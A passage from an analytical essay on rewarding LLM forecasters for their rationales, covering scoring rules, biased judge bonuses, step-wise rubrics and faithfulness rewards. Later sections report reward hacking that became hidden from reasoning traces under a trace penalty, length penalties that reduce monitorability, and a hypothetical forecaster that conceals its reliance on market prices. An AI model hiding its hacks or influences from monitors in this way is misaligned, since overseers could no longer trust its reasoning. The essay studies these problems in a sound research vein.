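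Two of the rules were the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The spherical score rewards a forecast by

r / √(p² + (1 − p)²),

where r is the probability given to the actual outcome. The other two belong to a family called beta scores, which differ in where on the probability scale they penalize errors most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5. These are the results on 965 new questions:

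| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Under all five rules, the best answer is the true probability, and four of the rules led to almost the same accuracy. But the longest outputs were about seven times as long as the shortest, and they came from the least accurate of the five trained models. A reader who preferred longer rationales, as the tournament's raters did, would have favoured that model.

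The scoring rules may not consistently produce these differences in length, because the main comparison trained only one model per rule. But the differences show that two forecasters can be about equally accurate and write rationales of very different lengths. The extra text in the longer rationales could describe real influences on the forecast, or it could be filler that the reward never discouraged.

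### Keeping the text readable

The text can deteriorate when the reward doesn't depend on it. Without the division, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or left sentences unfinished. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to large, noisy training data and to rewards that don't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones.

They therefore added a scorer that took away points for passages in the wrong language, nonsense, and traces that didn't explain the final answer. With this scorer and the larger set of questions, gibberish became less common, though some broken sentences remained.

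The same scorer could also add points for the quality of the explanation. This bonus is the closest thing to a rationale reward in published work on training forecasters, but Turtel and colleagues did not test it separately, so it isn't clear whether it changed the forecasts or the explanations. A trace in fluent English passes all the other checks even if it attributes the forecast to the wrong evidence.

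### What a bonus for the rationale does to the probability

Suppose a language model judge gives each rationale a bonus, which the developer adds to the Brier reward with weight w. Suppose also that the judge tends to give larger bonuses to rationales for higher probabilities, so that the bonus is a × p for some positive number a. This could happen even if the developer didn't intend it, for example because a story about how an event comes about is more engaging than a list of reasons why nothing will change.

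If the true probability is q, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + w·a·p.

To find the best forecast, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

−2(p − q) + w·a = 0, so p = q + w·a/2.

With q = 0.60 and w·a = 0.20, the model does best by answering 0.70. This worsens its expected Brier score by (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01 but adds 0.02 to its reward from the judge. The best answer to every question is inflated by the same 0.10, up to a maximum of 1. An event with a true probability of 0.05 gets a forecast of 0.15, and any event with a true probability above 0.90 gets a forecast of 1.

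A judge who likes confident rationales causes a different distortion. If the bonus is a × |p − 0.5| and w·a is again 0.20, the model scores best on average by forecasting 0.70 when the true probability is 0.60, and 0.30 when it is 0.40. When the true probability is 0.50, forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60 score equally well, and both score better than 0.50. A model that maximized this score would never give a forecast between 0.40 and 0.60, however uncertain the event.

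If the bonus doesn't depend on p, both problems disappear and the best forecast is again p = q. A developer can reduce the dependence by hiding the probability from the judge, but the rationale's wording can still roughly reveal it, as in "a cut is very likely".

Even a bonus that is independent of p can make forecasts worse, because the model uses its reasoning to arrive at q. Suppose one way of reasoning leads to an average Brier score of 0.180, and the judge gives it 0.5. Another leads to 0.185, but the judge gives it 0.8 because it is longer and cites more facts. If the bonus's weight, w, is 0.05, the total rewards are −0.155 and −0.145, so training favours the second. The model still reports what it believes, but it has learned a slightly worse way of forming its beliefs. In this example, training favours the second way whenever w is above about 0.017.

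The model will learn to write rationales that the judge scores highly. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to rationales that cite base rates, the model will cite them whether or not they affect its forecast.

### Why outcomes may not be enough

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue for rewarding more than the outcome, partly because outcomes are noisy. Even an expert can't know early in a close presidential campaign who will win, so the result is a poor guide to whether an early forecast was good. Elections are also rare, so there are few similar cases to average over.

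The noise is substantial. If the true probability is 0.70, a forecast of 0.80 scores 0.01 worse on average than one of 0.70. But it scores 0.05 better on the 70% of questions where the event happens and 0.15 worse on the other 30%. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09, so it would take roughly 340 such questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error. A judge who notices that the second rollout miscounted the days until the meeting could correct that mistake after a single question.

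But noise alone isn't a strong reason to reward text, because the probability can be trained on less noisy targets. Lee and colleagues discuss training on the market price as well as the outcome. If the price is 0.72, a forecast of 0.70 immediately scores better than one of 0.80. A model trained only to match the price would struggle to do better than the market, so they suggest combining the two. They describe an earlier system that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 0.60 and the event happened, any forecast from 0.60 to 0.75 counted as correct.

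Lee and colleagues also argue that a model can earn a good reward without proper reasoning more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. A wrong proof rarely ends in the right number, but a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. When the guess is right, training reinforces the whole rollout, including the bad reasoning. To counter this, they propose extra rewards, such as one for consistent reasoning and one for answering related questions.

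Asking extra questions seems safer than rewarding consistency, because the answers can be checked. A model that forecasts a rate cut could also forecast next month's inflation figure, and the software could score both with a proper scoring rule. That would reward an understanding of the economy without anyone judging the prose. A reward for consistency depends on what the judge counts as consistent, and a trace that starts from a conclusion and argues only for it is consistent.

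### Rubrics and judges in mathematics and coding

Rewards for reasoning have improved accuracy in mathematics, where they are easier to test. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much bad reasoning is reinforced by a reward for the final answer alone. A language model judged every step in 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. Half of the solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. Rewarding only the final answer encourages the wrong steps in the first group and discourages the right steps in the second.

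Xie and colleagues wrote a *rubric*, or marking scheme, for each of 16,000 problems. GPT-5 solved each problem several times, and then listed what distinguished its correct solutions from its flawed ones. During training, a smaller model marked each new solution against the list. In one version, the marks for a solution were combined into a single score. In the other, each mark applied only to the step it concerned. These are the average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems:

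| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Right answers only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Right answers and a rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Right answers and a rubric score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Scoring the whole solution helped only a little, and scoring each step helped more. Xie and colleagues also found that scoring the whole solution taught the model to correct and recheck itself excessively, which looks diligent. On one set of competition problems, 48.1% of its solutions kept going back over the same reasoning, compared with 26.5% when each step was scored.

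It's less clear that the rubric caused the circling, because 56.8% of the original model's solutions also circled by the same definition. The increase in self-correcting phrases is better evidence. The average per solution rose from 0.9 in the original model to 25.4 with the whole-solution score. But there is no figure for a model trained only on right answers, which might also have learned to check its work more often.

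The researchers report a "faithful reasoning rate", the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps. It rose from 34.5% with the whole-solution score to 46.7% with marks for each step, in a test of only 30 problems. The rate measures whether the reasoning is correct, but a correct argument can still be an untrue account of how the model got its answer.

*Correct Is Not Enough* tests a further idea, which is to reward reasoning for being useful to someone else. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained one model, the planner, to write reasoning about coding problems. A second model, the executor, read the problem and the reasoning and wrote the program. The executor never changed, so any improvement had to come from better reasoning. The reward was

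0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

Success is whether the program passed its tests. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. Uplift is how much more often the executor succeeded with the reasoning than without it. It is a kind of insertion test in which the rationale is the inserted text.

The quality score came from a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained on sound reasoning and on copies of it with deliberate mistakes. They also tried replacing this model with an ordinary language model that followed the same grading instructions.

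| Reward for the planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Success only | 52.3% |
| Success and quality from the trained reward model, without uplift | 51.6% |
| Success and quality from an ordinary judge, with uplift | 51.5% |
| Success and quality from the trained reward model, with uplift | 54.9% |

The ordinary judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples, so it could hardly tell good reasoning from bad. A developer who asks a language model to grade a forecaster's rationales could easily have the same problem. However, the trained reward model did no better than the ordinary judge when the reward ignored uplift. Reasoning that reads well may still lack the detail the executor needs.

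Small differences in this table mean little. Measuring uplift with five trials instead of three lowered the result from 54.9% to 53.2%, a larger change than the difference between the ordinary judge and no judge. So the experiment is decent evidence that the full reward helps, but it doesn't show that the ordinary judge did harm.

Forecasting lacks some of what made these rewards work. GPT-5's rubrics came from comparing solutions known to be right with solutions known to be wrong. A forecast of 0.70 isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen, so sorting forecasts by outcome would label much good reasoning as wrong. A rubric for forecasts could still cover facts, dates and arithmetic, which a judge can check. It couldn't easily cover how much weight to give evidence such as a speech, which often determines the probability.

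Uplift carries over better to forecasting. A fixed forecaster could read the rationale with the probability removed, and the reward could be the improvement in the fixed forecaster's Brier score. This would favour informative rationales, but it wouldn't make them faithful, since a model could base its forecast on the market price and write a rationale about unemployment that still helps the fixed forecaster.

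### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

The main argument against rewarding rationales is that a model can satisfy the judge by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning trace.

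According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the trace, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty on the trace caused the change.

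If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of how many hacks there were, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the traces didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number with some mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in vocabulary must therefore have come from the model writing less about each hack. Anyone reading the traces would have missed many more hacks than before, but nearly two thirds were still mentioned.

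This was one small run that Google analysed afterwards, and it did not involve forecasting, but the same incentive could easily arise in forecasting. Prophet Arena's prompt instructs models not to rely on market data alone. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster with a judge who enforces that instruction by marking down rationales that lean on the market price. Using the price would still raise the model's Brier reward, because it makes forecasts more accurate, but mentioning it would lower the judge's reward. The model would get the highest total by relying on the price and writing about something else, so training would produce the kind of unmentioned influence that removal tests are designed to detect.

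Developers can create a similar pressure without judging the content. Long traces take more compute, so some training penalizes length. *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026) reports that this can shorten a model's reasoning while hiding the influence that drives its answer. One likely reason is that mentioning an influence adds tokens without improving the answer. If a forecaster can use the market price without writing about it, it can leave out a sentence about the price without making its forecast worse.

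A more reassuring LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, describes training the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a penalty on the length of correct answers. Lazy and shortcut strategies became more common, but the post concludes that overall the penalty had no critically bad side effects. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can behave much as it did before while its reasoning reveals less about why.

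### Rewarding faithfulness itself

A judge can't tell whether a rationale is faithful just by reading it. But training software can rerun the model on an altered prompt, as the removal and insertion tests do, and reward the rationale for matching how the probability changes.

The simplest version rewards the model for mentioning a factor if it changed the model's decision and for leaving it out if it didn't. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the training software makes an altered copy of a prompt, then records whether the alteration changed the model's decision (I) and whether the model's explanation mentions the altered factor (M). The model is rewarded when M = I. The researchers also set out to test whether what the model learns carries over to other kinds of alteration, for example from random inserted words to hints about what the user believes.

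This reward avoids a weakness of simple insertion tests, which a model can pass by mentioning everything. But if only 10% of the alterations change the decision, a model that never mentions any of them still gets 90% of the possible reward. To prevent this, training would need roughly equal numbers of alterations that do and don't change the decision, or a larger reward for the rarer kind.

Other methods use an observer, as Mayne and colleagues did in their experiment on whether explanations help predict a model's answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes one such method. The software creates a pair of similar questions, and the model answers the first several times and the second once. The observer, called a simulator, reads each reasoning trace for the first question and predicts the model's answer to the second. Traces that lead to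 a correct prediction become positive training examples, and the rest become negative ones. Another language model rewrites some of the unfaithful traces to provide more positive examples. According to the paper, the training made traces more useful for predicting the model's answers and made it easier to detect when a planted cue had influenced an answer.

However, training can also make explanations match behaviour by changing the behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also scores explanations by how well an observer can predict the model from them, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An explanation of that rule would be perfectly accurate and easy to apply, but the rule is bad. The forecasting equivalent is a model that always copies the market price and reports that it does. Its rationales would be completely faithful, but it would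 score well below the best system on ForecastBench.

A developer would therefore combine a faithfulness reward with the Brier reward, and this can still cost some accuracy. Suppose the right forecast is 0.70 with the market price and 0.45 without it. The model moves a share x of the way from 0.45 to 0.70, but can't or doesn't put the price's influence into words. An observer who reads the rationale predicts that deleting the price would change nothing, and is wrong by 0.25x. If the faithfulness penalty is the square of that error with weight w, the avoidable loss is

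(0.25)² × [(1 − x)² + w·x²].

This is smallest when x = 1/(1 + w). With w = 0.25, x is 0.8, so the model forecasts 0.65 instead of 0.70, and its expected Brier score is 0.0025 worse. If the rationale correctly describes the price's influence, the second term disappears and the model can use the price fully.

So the reward encourages disclosure, as intended, but it also discourages using evidence that the model can't describe. This matters little for a market price, which takes one sentence to report. It could matter more for forecasts that depend on dozens of weak clues, where a good forecaster may rely on a general impression that no short text could convey. The calculation is only a sketch, because real training may not reach the optimum, and having to identify its influences might also help a model detect bad ones.

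The measurement problems of the removal tests would also affect training. A model that honestly cites one of two articles reporting the same fact would lose points, and the software would have to run each altered prompt several times to avoid rewarding noise.

### The experiment nobody has run on forecasters

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of forecasters trained with and without a reward for the rationale, or trained a forecaster with a faithfulness reward. A small team could run the experiment, since the 14-billion-parameter forecaster was trained on one machine with eight processors and its scorer can already add points for explanations.

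A researcher would train four versions of one model on the same questions. The first would get only the Brier reward. The second would also get a bonus from a judge who sees both the rationale and the probability. For the third, the judge would see the rationale with the probability removed. For the fourth, an observer would replace the judge and predict, from the rationale, how the forecast changes when an article or a market price is deleted. Each version would need several training runs with different random starting points, since runs can differ by chance.

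Comparing the second version with the first would show whether a judge who sees the number distorts it. Comparing only their accuracy would be slow, because a steady exaggeration of 5 points raises the Brier score by only 0.0025. For events with a true probability around 0.70, it would take about 1,300 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions give to the same questions would be much quicker, because it doesn't depend on how the events turn out. If the second version's forecasts are consistently higher, or further from 0.5, the judge is a likely cause.

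To measure faithfulness, the researcher would run removal tests on new questions and the test described earlier that varies the market price between runs. A different model from the one used in training should judge the rationales, since the forecasters will have learned to write rationales that the training judge scores highly. Some of the tests should use changes that never appeared in training, such as asking for the probability that the event won't happen. Otherwise the fourth version might do well only because it has learned to mention market prices.

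The result to watch for is the one from Google's run. If the versions trained with a judge follow the market price as closely as the first version but mention it less often, the reward has made the rationales less faithful, even if the judge's scores rise and the forecasts remain just as accurate.
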